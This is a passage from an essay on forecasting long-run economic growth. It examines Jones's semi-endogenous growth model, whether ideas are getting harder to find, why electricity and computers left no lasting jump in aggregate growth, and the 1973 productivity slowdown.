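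Bond, Leblebicioglu and Schiantarelli (2004), in *Capital Accumulation and Growth*, found a more technical weakness in Jones's method. A temporary shock that lifts output this year raises this year's growth and lowers next year's, when output falls back. Ordinary regressions of growth on its own past ignore this link, so they underestimate how long changes in growth last and may also misestimate the effect of investment. Using a method that avoids the problem, Bond, Leblebicioglu and Schiantarelli (2010), in *Capital accumulation and growth*, found that investment raises long-run growth in a sample of 75 countries. The result holds for the poorer countries on their own but not for the rich members of the OECD.

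McGrattan was right that Jones's evidence against AK models was weaker than he claimed, and the question is still open for poorer countries. Her defence is little help in forecasting growth at the frontier, where the link between investment and long-run growth is least certain. It also doesn't help the research-based models, because averaging the data doesn't remove the fivefold rise in the number of researchers.

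### Growth from an expanding number of researchers

Jones's own solution, the semi-endogenous model, keeps the idea that researchers produce growth but lets research become harder as knowledge accumulates. In the version of his 2022 paper, income per person is proportional to $A^{\sigma}$, and knowledge grows according to

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where $R$ is the number of researchers. If $\lambda$ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If $\beta$ is above 0, each further 1 percent gain in knowledge takes more research than the last. Setting $\beta$ to 0 and $\lambda$ to 1 brings back the models that Jones rejected.

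Knowledge can grow at a constant rate $g_A$ only if the right-hand side stays constant. That requires $R^{\lambda}$ to grow as fast as $A^{\beta}$, so $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$. Income grows $\sigma$ times as fast as knowledge:

$$g_y = \sigma g_A = \frac{\lambda\sigma}{\beta}\, g_R = \gamma\, g_R$$

Income growth now depends on the growth rate of the number of researchers, $g_R$, rather than their number. The share of people doing research cannot rise forever, so in the long run $g_R$ equals population growth $n$, and $g_y = \gamma n$.

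Jones sets $\gamma$ to one third. If the number of researchers doubles once and then grows at its old rate, income ends up 26 percent higher than it would have been, but its growth returns to its earlier rate. The return can be slow. If knowledge is growing by 2 percent a year and its long-run rate is 1 percent, half of the excess disappears in 14 years when $\beta$ is 3, roughly Jones's estimate for the American economy, and in 41 years when $\beta$ is 1.

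The model can therefore reproduce steady growth even as the number of researchers multiplies. In Jones's account of the period since the 1950s, the labour force grew by about 1 percent a year and the share of people doing research by about 2 percent, so research effort grew by 3 percent. In the model, income growth from research is a third of that, or 1 percentage point a year. This contribution stays at 1 point as long as research effort grows by 3 percent, but two thirds of it comes from the rising share of people doing research, which must eventually stop rising.

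### A steady line from temporary forces

In the full accounting, rising education and a rising research share account for 1.2 of America's 2 percentage points of growth, and population growth accounts for only 0.3. Jones describes population growth's share as around 20 percent, but 0.3 out of 2 is 15 percent, the figure he gives in his 2023 paper.

Some of these estimates are much more reliable than others. The education estimate uses well-measured data on schooling and on how earnings rise with it. The 0.3 points for better use of talent come from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, and Jones says he included the number only tentatively. Another study he cites found that American manufacturing had become worse at directing resources to its most productive plants, although measurement error may explain most of the apparent decline.

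How much of the growth from new ideas comes from a rising research share, and how much from population growth, depends almost entirely on $\gamma$. Jones has to explain 1 point of growth from new ideas with two unknowns, $\gamma$ and the true growth of the research share. If $\gamma$ is a third, the share grew by 2 percent a year and long-run growth is 0.3 percent. If $\gamma$ is a half, the share grew by 1 percent and long-run growth is 0.5 percent. If $\gamma$ is 1, the share did not rise and growth can continue at 1 percent. After a century, income would be about twice as high at the highest of these long-run rates as at the lowest. Official counts of researchers suggest a low $\gamma$, but they mostly cover formal research and miss much other innovation, such as the work of starting a new kind of business.

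This accounting is also in some tension with Jones's 1995 argument. He objected then that the rejected theories could survive only if their causes had offset one another by an "astonishing coincidence". His own explanation depends on a milder coincidence, in which schooling, women's employment, research and the use of talent all rose at rates that together kept growth near 2 percent, instead of the 0.3 percent that population growth alone would have supported. The coincidence is not absurd, since schooling did rise quite evenly, from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century. But the accounting starts in the 1950s and the line starts in 1870, so the accounting does not explain why different forces produced much the same growth in the first eighty years.

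If Jones is right, steady growth in the past is poor evidence that growth will continue at the same rate. The theory that best reconciles steady growth with the rise in research also predicts that growth will eventually slow, and some of the temporary forces behind it are already weakening. Americans born in the 1970s got almost 14 years of education, and later generations have got no more. American research employment grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent from 2003 to 2018. If that slowdown were permanent, the model implies that long-run growth would fall by the same proportion. Fertility in rich countries is about 1.7 children per woman, below the level that keeps a population constant. In the model, if the population shrinks, income per person approaches a ceiling and stops growing.

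The decline could still take a very long time to arrive. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work in research. Growth in research employment has slowed in the OECD countries, but most of the slowdown disappears when China and Russia are included. Jones calculates that if economic development multiplied the number of researchers in the world by three to seven, and half the effect came within a century, growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year higher during that century. Removing the barriers that keep women out of invention could add as much as another 0.3 points. Machines might also take over part of the research. Someone who accepts the whole theory could therefore still forecast growth well above 0.3 percent for the next hundred years.

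### Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

The prediction of a slowdown depends on $\beta$ being above zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence. It compares the growth of research effort with the growth of productivity in the whole economy and in individual industries, firms and products. Its best-known example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, or 35 percent growth a year, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If research had stayed as productive as it was at the start, chip density would have been growing 18 times faster by the end.

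Chips are one of the mildest cases, with a $\beta$ of about 0.2, compared with 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields and about 3 for the economy as a whole. The economy-wide figure adds little to Jones's original test, since it again compares rising research effort with steady or falling TFP growth. The industry studies add more because they also count against later models that tried to save the research-based theory. In those models, the number of products grows with the economy, so the number of researchers working on each one stays the same and growth stays steady. But for chips and several crops, research effort on a single product rose enormously and its progress did not speed up.

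Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute this reading. They find that American firms produce more patents per unit of research spending than they used to, and that firms whose patenting grows faster still have faster productivity growth, by about as much as before. The growth that patents do not account for has declined. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists further objections, including that the measurements are flawed, and notes that other researchers have criticised the objections.

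The two results conflict less than their titles suggest, because Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a given percentage gain in productivity, and a patent can be worth much more or less than that. Still, if Fort and colleagues are right, the obstacle to faster growth may lie outside firms' research, for example in how new methods spread. Adding researchers would then do less for growth than Jones's model implies. Either way, keeping growth at 2 percent has taken a rapidly increasing amount of research.

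### Why a rule without causes can forecast better

Jones tested the rejected theories with the actual figures for investment and research, so errors in predicting those inputs cannot explain why the theories did worse than the trend line. A real forecaster would also have had to predict the inputs, which can make even a correct theory less accurate than a trend.

Suppose growth really does equal $bx$ plus a small remainder $e$, where $x$ is a cause and $b$ is the strength of its effect. The forecaster has to use estimates $\hat b$ and $\hat x$. The error in the forecast is then approximately

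$$b(\hat x - x) + x(\hat b - b) - e$$

The first term comes from misjudging the cause and the second from misjudging its effect. If $b$ is a third and research effort grows by 3 percent a year, a typical error of 1 percentage point in forecasting research growth changes the contribution of ideas in Jones's model by about 0.3 points a year. A typical error of 0.1 in estimating $b$ changes it by about the same amount. If the two errors are unrelated, together they come to about 0.45 points a year, which changes income by more than half over a century. Forecasts of education, employment and the use of talent would have their own errors. By comparison, the line fitted to 1880–1929 underestimated growth by only about 0.3 points a year up to 2026.

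A trend includes the combined effect of all the causes of growth, including those that nobody has identified. If schooling adds less to growth and research makes up the difference, the trend line needs no adjustment, and a forecaster who models only one of these changes does worse than one who models neither. Extrapolating the trend loses this advantage when the causes stop behaving as they did in the past.

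A theory should therefore help most when forecasters can see a large change in a cause well in advance and know roughly how much it will affect growth. American education nearly meets both conditions. Most of the people who will be working in twenty years have already left school or are there now, and they have hardly more schooling than the generation before them. If the half a percentage point that education used to add to growth disappears and nothing replaces it, growth falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. A forecaster can make that correction to the trend line without predicting how many researchers the world will have in 2100.

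## Electricity, computers and the missing jump in aggregate growth

Electric power and computers changed how people live and work, but neither left an obvious lasting jump in the growth of GDP per person. On Conversable Economist, Timothy Taylor imagines someone in 1970 who knew that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper over the next half-century, and asks whether that person would have predicted that American income would keep growing at 2 percent a year. Most people would probably have forecast much faster growth, as they might have in 1880 if they had known how far electric power would spread.

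Economists call inventions of this kind general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition in the 1990s, and Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) summarise it in *General Purpose Technologies*. Such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving so that its users' costs keep falling, and makes it easier to invent new products and processes. Most technologies do all three to some extent, so the difference is one of degree. Some lists of general-purpose technologies have grown so long that David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, doubt whether that many revolutions could have happened. Steam, electricity and computing are the least disputed cases.

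### Factories rebuilt around the electric motor

Thomas Edison opened a large power station in New York in 1882, and a factory first used an electric motor about two years later. Devine (1983) found that steam engines still provided around 80 percent of the power for driving machinery at the turn of the century. *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, compiled by Atack and Bateman, shows that electric motors made up 4.5 percent of factory horsepower in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 55 percent in 1919 and 82 percent in 1929. By 1929, nearly 70 percent of homes also had electricity.

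The economic historian Paul David explained why electricity took so long to raise productivity. In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many of the first factories to electrify kept the shafts and used an electric motor to turn them. Others divided the shafts into sections and gave each group of machines its own motor. Both methods saved some energy, but the building and the flow of work stayed much the same.

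The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They could also arrange machines in the order materials passed through the plant and alter one department without stopping the others. But few owners would scrap a working factory to get these advantages. Most of the change had to wait until power from the regional utilities became much cheaper, after about 1914, and firms were building many new plants, in the 1920s.

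TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades before 1919, and by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth picked up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. David and Wright attribute the acceleration partly to electricity and partly to changes in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright estimate that unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing's TFP growth in the 1920s, a little under half of the total.

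### Electricity, computers and steam compared

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," which became known as the productivity paradox. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon. He compared computing and communications equipment with electricity, and in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) he made similar estimates for steam over a longer period. For each technology he added up the new equipment's contribution to growth and the productivity gains in the industries that supplied it. For electricity he could also include the gains from reorganising factories.

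| Technology and country | Period | Contribution to growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

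By these estimates, computers were already in the productivity statistics when Solow made his remark. They supplied about 30 percent of the growth in American GDP per person between 1974 and 1990, about the same as electricity's share between 1899 and 1929. Growth was disappointing in those years because other sources had weakened.

Steam's effect on growth was slower and smaller. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam still provided no more power in Britain than water did, and the annual cost of one steam horsepower was the same as in 1800. Costs then fell as engineers learned to build safe high-pressure engines. Even at steam's peak, two thirds of its contribution to growth came from railways. Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years to have its main effect on productivity, and electricity about 40.

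Steam's contribution was clearly the smallest of the three, but the ranking of electricity and computing is much less certain. Without the gains from reorganisation, which Crafts could not estimate for computing, electricity's contribution in the 1920s falls from 0.98 to about 0.3 points. However, American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality improvements, and no comparable adjustment exists for electrical machinery. Removing the computer adjustment would lower computing's contribution before 1995 by almost 0.2 points, to roughly the same level as electricity's over 1899–1929.

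### Why fast progress in one sector adds little to the total

A sector's contribution to growth is roughly its share of output multiplied by its own productivity growth. For the whole economy,

$$g \approx \sum_i s_i\, g_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of sector $i$ and $g_i$ its productivity growth. A sector with 2 percent of output that improves by 20 percent a year therefore adds 0.4 percentage points. A sector with 40 percent of output would add the same amount by improving only 1 percent a year.

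This arithmetic explains how electricity could add about as much to growth as computing, even though computing improved far more. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that, relative to consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers became 10,000 times cheaper in four decades. In the late 1990s, productivity in making semiconductors rose by 49 percent a year, but semiconductors were only 0.9 percent of output, so this added less than half a point to overall growth. Unit drive added only 2.4 points a year to productivity growth in manufacturing, but because manufacturing was about 30 percent of the economy, this added 0.7 points to overall growth.

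The hundred-million-fold rise in computing power is about 45 percent a year for fifty years. If computing had been a steady 1 percent of output and all of the improvement had counted as productivity growth, it would have added about 0.45 points to annual growth, almost a quarter of a 2 percent rate. That contribution would have been the same in the fiftieth year as in the first. However large the cumulative improvement becomes, a sector makes total growth accelerate only if its progress speeds up or its share of output rises.

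Falling prices tend to keep computing's share of output from rising. If the price of computing falls by 30 percent, buyers have to buy 43 percent more just to keep their spending constant. Until about 2000 they increased their purchases by more than enough to do this. In the figures Crafts used in 2003, the industries making computing and communications equipment grew from 1.4 percent of output in 1974–1990 to 2.5 percent in 1996–2001. A chart in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) uses a broader measure and shows information technology at roughly 3 to 4.5 percent of value added since 1985. Falling cost shares therefore cannot have wiped out computing's contribution to growth. Falling prices only kept that contribution from growing nearly as fast as computing power. Jones attributes this to weak links, the slowly improving tasks that still limit what people can do with a faster computer.

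The arithmetic is less informative about a technology's effects on the sectors that use it, because it counts them only as higher productivity growth in those sectors and does not show what caused that growth. In the 1920s such effects made up most of electricity's contribution. The puzzle about computers is therefore why they did so little for the other 95 percent of the economy, or why their effects there took so long to appear.

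### Slow spread and uncounted investment

One explanation is that useful technologies take decades to have their full effect. A technology that eventually raises income by 30 percent, but takes fifty years to do so, adds only about half a percentage point a year to growth. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of each technology's era to the year when it reached 1 percent of horsepower or capital in the typical industry, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computing. Computing spread less evenly across industries than electricity did. By 1975 a few industries already had more than 5 percent of their capital in computers and software, while others bought hardly any until after 1985. Households adopted personal computers about as quickly as they had adopted electricity, although the price of computing was falling far faster.

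If a new technology spreads slowly, productivity growth should be weak at first and surge later. The electricity and computer eras both began with slower productivity growth than in the preceding decades, and both later had a surge, electricity in the 1920s and computers between 1995 and 2004. Syverson (2026) estimates that past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. An extra point for one decade leaves income about 10 percent above its old path, which would barely show on a logarithmic chart covering 150 years. An extra 1.5 points for two decades leaves it about a third higher, which would show unless growth from other sources was slowing at the same time. Slow spread accounts well for the delay, but it doesn't explain why growth has shown no lasting rise after two such technologies in succession.

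Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, give another reason why productivity looks worse than it is in the early years of a new technology. When a firm pays staff to redesign its operations around the technology, their wages count as a cost, but the redesign does not count as output. If the same people had built an office building, the national accounts would have counted it as investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are reorganising. Later, the redesigned operations help to produce goods and services, but statisticians have no record of this asset, so they attribute its contribution to productivity growth and overstate it. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a J shape.

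Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in the working-paper version of *The Productivity J-Curve*, calculate that with these investments included, American TFP was 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The corrected level therefore rose by about 4 percent relative to the official one over those thirteen years, or 0.3 points a year. This is a large correction relative to TFP growth in private business, which Jones put at only 0.6 percent a year after 2003. Even with it, growth would have been far from a boom, and most of the correction affects when growth appears in the statistics.

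Syverson notes that the J-curve's period of understated growth can last well over a decade, so slow measured growth does not prove that a new technology is failing. But measured growth would also be slow if the technology were having little effect. To tell the two cases apart in time to be useful, a forecaster would need direct evidence that firms are making the investments behind the J-curve.

### Benefits that GDP leaves out

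People get many benefits from computers that they don't pay for, such as online maps, searches and video calls, and GDP includes almost none of their value. To explain the missing jump by raising true growth from 2 to 3 percent a year over the past fifty years, these uncounted benefits would have had to grow from nothing to 63 percent of measured GDP, or about $54,000 per American in 2024. It is hard to believe that free services, though valuable, are worth more than half as much as everything else the economy produces. If the uncounted benefits had instead reached 10 percent of GDP after fifty years, they would have added about 0.2 points to annual growth.

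Estimates of earlier growth would need correcting too. Electric light, refrigeration and radio also brought benefits far beyond their price, and early estimates of output included much less adjustment for quality than today's do. Adding the missing benefits in every period might raise estimated growth throughout without making it faster after 1970 than before.

Some benefits that seem to be missing from GDP are counted in it indirectly. Jovanovic and Rousseau cite research arguing that electrical appliances cut the time needed for housework and so helped more women take paid jobs. GDP includes what those women produced at work, so this benefit of electricity raised GDP per person without raising output per hour.

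### New technologies that keep growth from falling

Jones suggests another possibility, which he calls pessimistic, that growth would have slowed without the great inventions. On this view, the gains from each technology eventually run out, and growth stays near 2 percent only because another technology takes over.

The estimates that Crafts used in 2003 fit this surprisingly well. American output per hour grew by 1.36 percent a year in 1974–1990, and computing and communications contributed half of that. In the late 1990s growth rose to 2.43 percent and their contribution to 1.79 points. The contribution of everything else hardly moved:

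| Period | Growth of output per hour | Computing and communications | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43 | 1.79 | 0.64 |

Without computers, output per hour would probably have grown by more than 0.7 percent a year. Crafts warns that this kind of accounting measures what a technology contributed, not how much slower growth would have been without it. Firms that bought computers would otherwise have bought something else, and the engineers who designed them would have worked on other things. Some of computing's contribution therefore replaced growth that would have come from elsewhere. This helps explain why a new technology can account for a large part of growth without raising the total by as much.

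If Jones is right, growth should slow when one technology is running out and the next is not yet ready. Economists have long suggested that this happened in Britain in the late nineteenth century, between steam and electricity. Crafts found little support for the idea. Industry was still adding steam power quickly after 1870, and the loss of TFP growth from steam was only about 0.1 percentage points a year. The American record fits Jones's view better, since productivity grew quickly at the height of steam around 1870 and more slowly in the 1890s, when electricity was just arriving. But the slow spread of new technology would produce the same dip, so the dip doesn't show which explanation is right.

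Jones's suggestion is still the best available explanation for the lack of a lasting rise. It fits the evidence that a given percentage gain in productivity takes more and more research, and it allows new technologies to be as important as they seem. It doesn't explain why the replacements have been about the right size to keep growth steady. Part of the answer may be that no single technology had to be exactly the right size. Electricity supplied less than a third of growth over three decades, and the rest came from many other sources whose ups and downs could partly cancel.

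A forecaster who accepts this should not raise a forecast above the trend just because an important new technology has arrived, since the trend already includes the effects of a series of such technologies. To forecast faster growth, the forecaster has to argue that the new technology will have a larger effect than electricity or computing did, either because it improves a much bigger share of the economy or because it improves that share much faster. For growth to go from 2 to 30 percent, for example, annual productivity growth would have to rise by 50 percentage points in sectors making up 56 percent of output. Semiconductors have improved at about that pace, but they were less than 1 percent of output.

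### A break around 1930

Philippon (2023) presents serious evidence against the claim that no technology ever changed the growth rate. In *Additive Growth*, he tested American TFP from 1890 to 2019 for lasting changes and found only one, which he dates to 1933. He attributes it to the large-scale use of electricity and the internal combustion engine, including the many follow-on inventions of the 1930s. Solow (1957) had already noticed a break at about 1930 in his own data.

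In his 1995 search, Jones also found 1933 to be the most likely date for a jump in the growth of GDP per person, but the jump was nowhere near statistically significant. In Philippon's test, which uses TFP, the probability of seeing such a break by chance is practically zero. One reason for the difference is that TFP allows for changes in hours worked. In the Depression, people lost their jobs and output collapsed, so GDP per person alone doesn't show any improvement in technology.

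The other reason is that Philippon measures progress by the absolute amount TFP rises each year, not by its percentage growth. When he fits a model of percentage growth to the same data, the growth rate rises around 1930 but later falls back. His evidence therefore supports a lasting rise in the yearly gains, but not in the percentage rate that the 2 percent line describes.

The link to electricity is plausible but hard to prove from a single date. Factories had finished most of their conversion by 1929, and manufacturing productivity had started growing rapidly in 1919, fourteen years before the estimated break. Cars, aircraft and chemicals were also advancing in the same years. Philippon finds no second break after the spread of computers, so even on his interpretation only one of the two technologies changed the trend.

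Growth in GDP per person rose by about half a percentage point after 1929, but the rise appears only if the record is divided at that year. If a forecaster in 1929 had foreseen the rise, credited it to electricity and added half a point to the growth rate of the line fitted to 1880–1929, the forecast for 2026 would have been about 18 percent too high. Without that adjustment, the line was 27 percent too low.

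## The productivity slowdown of 1973

American output per hour grew much faster after the Second World War than before 1929, and by the 1960s forecasters were treating the faster rate as normal. Around 1973 growth fell by half, and it stayed low for more than twenty years. Forecasts that extended the post-war boom were far too high. But growth in GDP per person slowed much less, and GDP per person stayed close to its long-run trend of 2 percent annual growth during those years.

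### What forecasters expected

The boom had itself been a surprise. Fogel (2005) recalls in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth after World War II* that at the end of the war many economists feared permanent mass unemployment unless the government kept spending heavily. Instead, the American economy absorbed about 20 million soldiers and defence workers, and unemployment was below 3 percent by 1953. By the 1960s expectations had become optimistic.

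Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, futurists at the Hudson Institute, thought governments had learned how to keep economies stable and growing. Their *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) started from US output of $3,560 per person in 1965. For 2000 it gave a range from under $5,000 to over $15,000 in 1965 dollars, or growth of roughly 1 to 4.2 percent a year. Their best estimate of total output was close to the top of the range and implies more than $10,000 per person, even with the 320 million people they expected.

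The growth rates in Jones's 2015 paper imply that the actual figure was between $7,000 and $8,000. The forecast range contained the outcome, but it was so wide that almost any plausible outcome would have fallen within it, and the best estimate was at least a quarter too high. Growth of 2 percent a year from the 1965 figure gives $7,120.

Kahn and Wiener also listed 100 innovations that they thought likely by 2000, and Open Philanthropy found that about 45 percent of them came true. Kay, an economist who reread the list in the late 1990s, found that they had foreseen electronics very well but had badly overestimated progress in transport, energy and medicine. Their growth forecast was wrong even though they were right about computers.

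Official forecasters were more cautious. In articles of December 1973, collected in *The U.S. Economy in 1985* (1974), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected total output to grow by about 4 percent a year in 1968–80 and 3.2 percent in 1980–85. It predicted this slowdown only because falling birth rates would mean fewer new workers. It assumed that productivity in private business outside farming would keep growing at its "long-term rate" of 2.7 percent a year, and that pollution control and energy shortages would have at most a marginal effect on growth. The Bureau mentioned the Arab oil embargo, which had begun two months earlier, as an open question but did not change its projections.

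The table applies the Bureau's growth rates to 1973–84 and compares them with the actual rates in *Economic Outlook to 1995* (1985), a later Bureau article.

| | Projected growth, 1973–84 | Actual growth, 1973–84 |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 49% | 30% |
| Labour force | 18% | 27% |
| Output per worker | 26% | 4% |

The Bureau expected too few workers and far too much output from each of them. The two errors partly cancelled, so the error in the forecast of total output understates how wrong the Bureau was. *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?* (1982) found that extending the past growth rate would have improved the 1973 labour force projection, though not those of 1965 and 1970.

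Nordhaus (1972) had already reported, in *The Recent Productivity Slowdown*, that growth in output per hour fell from 3.11 percent a year in 1948–55 to 2.51 percent in 1955–65 and 1.88 percent in 1965–71. A forecaster who extended the last rate would have come close to what followed. But six years is a very short period to extrapolate from, and preferring its rate to the longer average would have been hard to justify in 1973.

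Forecasters were also slow to accept the slowdown once it had happened. A Citibank newsletter, *US productivity*, whose full title included advice to hold the obituaries, compared growth in output per hour of 0.8 percent a year in 1973–78 with a post-war trend of 2.4 percent. In 1981 the Bureau published three new projections, and Saunders (1981) explained that in all of them faster productivity growth would more than offset slower employment growth. The projected rates imply that output per worker would grow by 0.7 to 2.0 percent a year in 1980–85 and by 1.4 to 2.6 percent in 1985–90. Actual growth averaged 0.2 percent a year in 1973–77 and 0.5 percent in 1977–84.

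### Social Security's vanishing surplus

The Trustees of Social Security, the public pension system, have to look 75 years ahead. Until the early 1970s, their long-run projections assumed that wages and benefits would stay at current levels. In 1971 an advisory council recommended assuming that wages would rise with inflation and productivity. The Concord Coalition's *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund* explains that the projections then showed a large surplus, because payroll taxes rose with wages while benefits stayed fixed until Congress voted to raise them.

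Congress raised Social Security benefits in 1972 and tied later increases to inflation. For people still working, the new formula counted inflation twice, first through their higher wages and again through the higher percentage of those wages paid as a pension. Future pensions therefore depended heavily on how much faster wages grew than prices, which in the long run depends on productivity. The Concord Coalition calculates that a worker on average wages who retired in 2052 could have received from 37 to 79 percent of previous pay, depending on the assumptions, compared with 42 percent in 1972.

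In 1975, according to the Social Security Administration, the Trustees began to forecast a deficit in every future year, and the system did pay out more than it took in during 1975 and 1976. The General Accounting Office's *Social Security Actuarial Projections* found that each projection from 1973 to 1982 showed a larger long-run deficit than the one before, and attributed most of the change to the automatic benefit increases combined with a weak economy. Lower birth rates also worsened the outlook, so slower productivity growth was only part of the problem. But forecasters who make full use of new information should revise upwards about as often as downwards, so ten years of revisions in one direction suggest that the Trustees kept expecting a return to conditions that had ended.

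### The gap below the old line

In Jones's figures for American private business, output per hour grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.6 percent from 1973 to 1995. The slowdown was larger in western Europe and Japan, according to Maddison's estimates of GDP per person, which run to 1998. The last column shows how much a forecast would have exceeded the outcome if it had started from the actual 1973 level and used the earlier growth rate.

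| Measure | Growth before 1973 | Growth after 1973 | Final year | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output per hour | 3.3% | 1.6% | 1995 | 44% |
| US GDP per person | 2.50% | 1.82% | 1995 | 16% |
| Western Europe, GDP per person | 4.08% | 1.78% | 1998 | 75% |
| Japan, GDP per person | 8.05% | 2.34% | 1998 | 290% |

Japan was still catching up, so its old rate could not have continued for long. People projected such rates forward anyway. Fogel recalls a game of the 1960s and 1970s in which economists guessed when Soviet income per person would pass America's, and in the 1980s some of them played it again with Japan. Neither country overtook the United States. A forecaster who knew that Japan was catching up would have expected its growth to slow, but could not have known from that alone when it would slow or by how much.

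The 44 percent gap for the United States counts more against the idea of steady growth at the frontier, because the United States had no richer country to copy. But that gap is in productivity. The gap in GDP per person was only 16 percent, and even that comes from extrapolating from 23 unusually good years. A forecaster who started from the 1973 level and used the long-run rate of 2 percent would have overestimated GDP per person in 1995 by only 4 percent.

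### More people at work

GDP per person slowed less than output per hour mainly because a growing share of Americans had jobs. The large generation born after the war was reaching working age, and many more women were taking paid work. The share of women aged 16 and over in the labour force rose from about 45 percent in 1973 to 59 percent in 1995.

According to *Economic Outlook to 1995*, employment grew by about 2 percent a year between 1973 and 1984, while the population grew by about 1 percent. Output per person rose by roughly 16 percent over the period, but output per worker rose by only 4 percent, so more than two thirds of the growth in average income came from putting a larger share of the population to work. Jones later attributed only 0.2 percentage points of annual growth since the 1950s to rising employment, so its contribution was unusually large when productivity growth was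 weakest.

Nobody planned this offset, so the steadiness of the 2 percent line in these years was partly luck. The offset cannot continue indefinitely, because the share of people in work has a ceiling. People who moved into paid jobs also had less time for unpaid work at home, a loss that GDP leaves out.

Whether 1973 counts as a trend break depends on the measure. If growth in GDP per person varies by about 2 points from year to year, roughly the post-war norm, the averages before and after 1973 will typically differ by about 0.6 points by chance alone. The actual slowdown was 0.7 points, which is weak evidence of a break. The evidence from TFP is stronger. Philippon finds that post-war TFP growth varied by about 1.2 points from year to year, so chance would typically make the two averages differ by less than 0.4 points. On the usual definition of TFP, Jones's figures for private business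 imply a fall of about 1.6 points. The comparison is rough because Philippon's series covers the whole economy, but chance is a poor explanation for a fall of that size.

Other choices shrink or remove the slowdown. Darby, in *The US Productivity Slowdown*, argues that the new workers were younger and less experienced on average, so an hour of work in the 1970s was not the same input as an hour in the 1950s. After adjusting for age, sex, education and immigration, he finds the same average productivity growth in 1900–1929, 1929–1965 and 1965–1978. But his last period combines eight years before the usual break with five after it, and ends long before the slowdown did. In Jones's accounting, changes in the make-up of the workforce added 0.3 points a year to growth both before 1973 and from 1973 to 1990, so they explain none of the slowdown. In Philippon's work, the slowdown disappears because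 he expects TFP to rise by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage.

### Explanations for the slowdown

The obvious explanation for the slowdown was oil, whose price rose about fourfold within months of the embargo. Plosser (1999) notes in *Has the Productivity Boom Finally Arrived?* that productivity growth fell in many industrial countries from 1973. A cause common to all of them fits that pattern better than a purely American one.

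Nordhaus returned to the question in 2004 with data on individual industries since 1948. According to the NBER's *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (2005), which summarises his study, the worst slowdowns were in pipelines, car repair, and oil and gas extraction. Industries that the energy crises hit hard, including electricity, motor vehicles and airlines, accounted for about two thirds of the total slowdown. Nordhaus compared the oil shocks to an earthquake that did the most damage near its epicentre.

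This is the best evidence for the oil explanation, but it shows where productivity slowed, not why. A pipeline needs much the same staff whether it is full or half empty, so a fall in demand lowers its measured productivity at once. It is harder to see why the effect would last two decades. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, yet output per hour grew no faster in 1990–95 than in 1973–90. Nordhaus's own figures from 1972 also show growth weakening years before the embargo.

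Environmental and safety rules multiplied in the early 1970s. Firms that install filters use labour and capital to produce cleaner air, which GDP does not count, so measured productivity falls even if people are better off. However, American rules cannot explain the slowdown in Japan. The end of catch-up, by contrast, accounts for much of the slowdown abroad but little of it in the United States.

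Another view is that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century had already delivered most of their gains. By 1970 nearly every American home had electricity, most families had a car, and the main road network was largely built. This explanation fits the gradual decline that Nordhaus found between 1948 and 1971 better than the sudden drop after 1973, which the oil shocks help explain. The most reasonable account is probably that growth was already weakening slowly and the oil shocks made the decline abruptly worse, but nobody has worked out how much of the slowdown each cause explains.

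The economist Edward Denison, who specialised in dividing growth among its sources, examined the suggested causes in 1979 and found that most of the slowdown remained unexplained. Jones's accounting, which uses later data, leads to the same conclusion. The growth of TFP, the unexplained part, fell by about 2.4 points after 1973, which is more than the whole 1.7-point slowdown in output per hour. A rising ratio of capital to output offset part of the fall. Decades later, The National Interest's *What We Can Learn From America's 1970s and 2000s Economic Slowdowns* reported no clear single answer.

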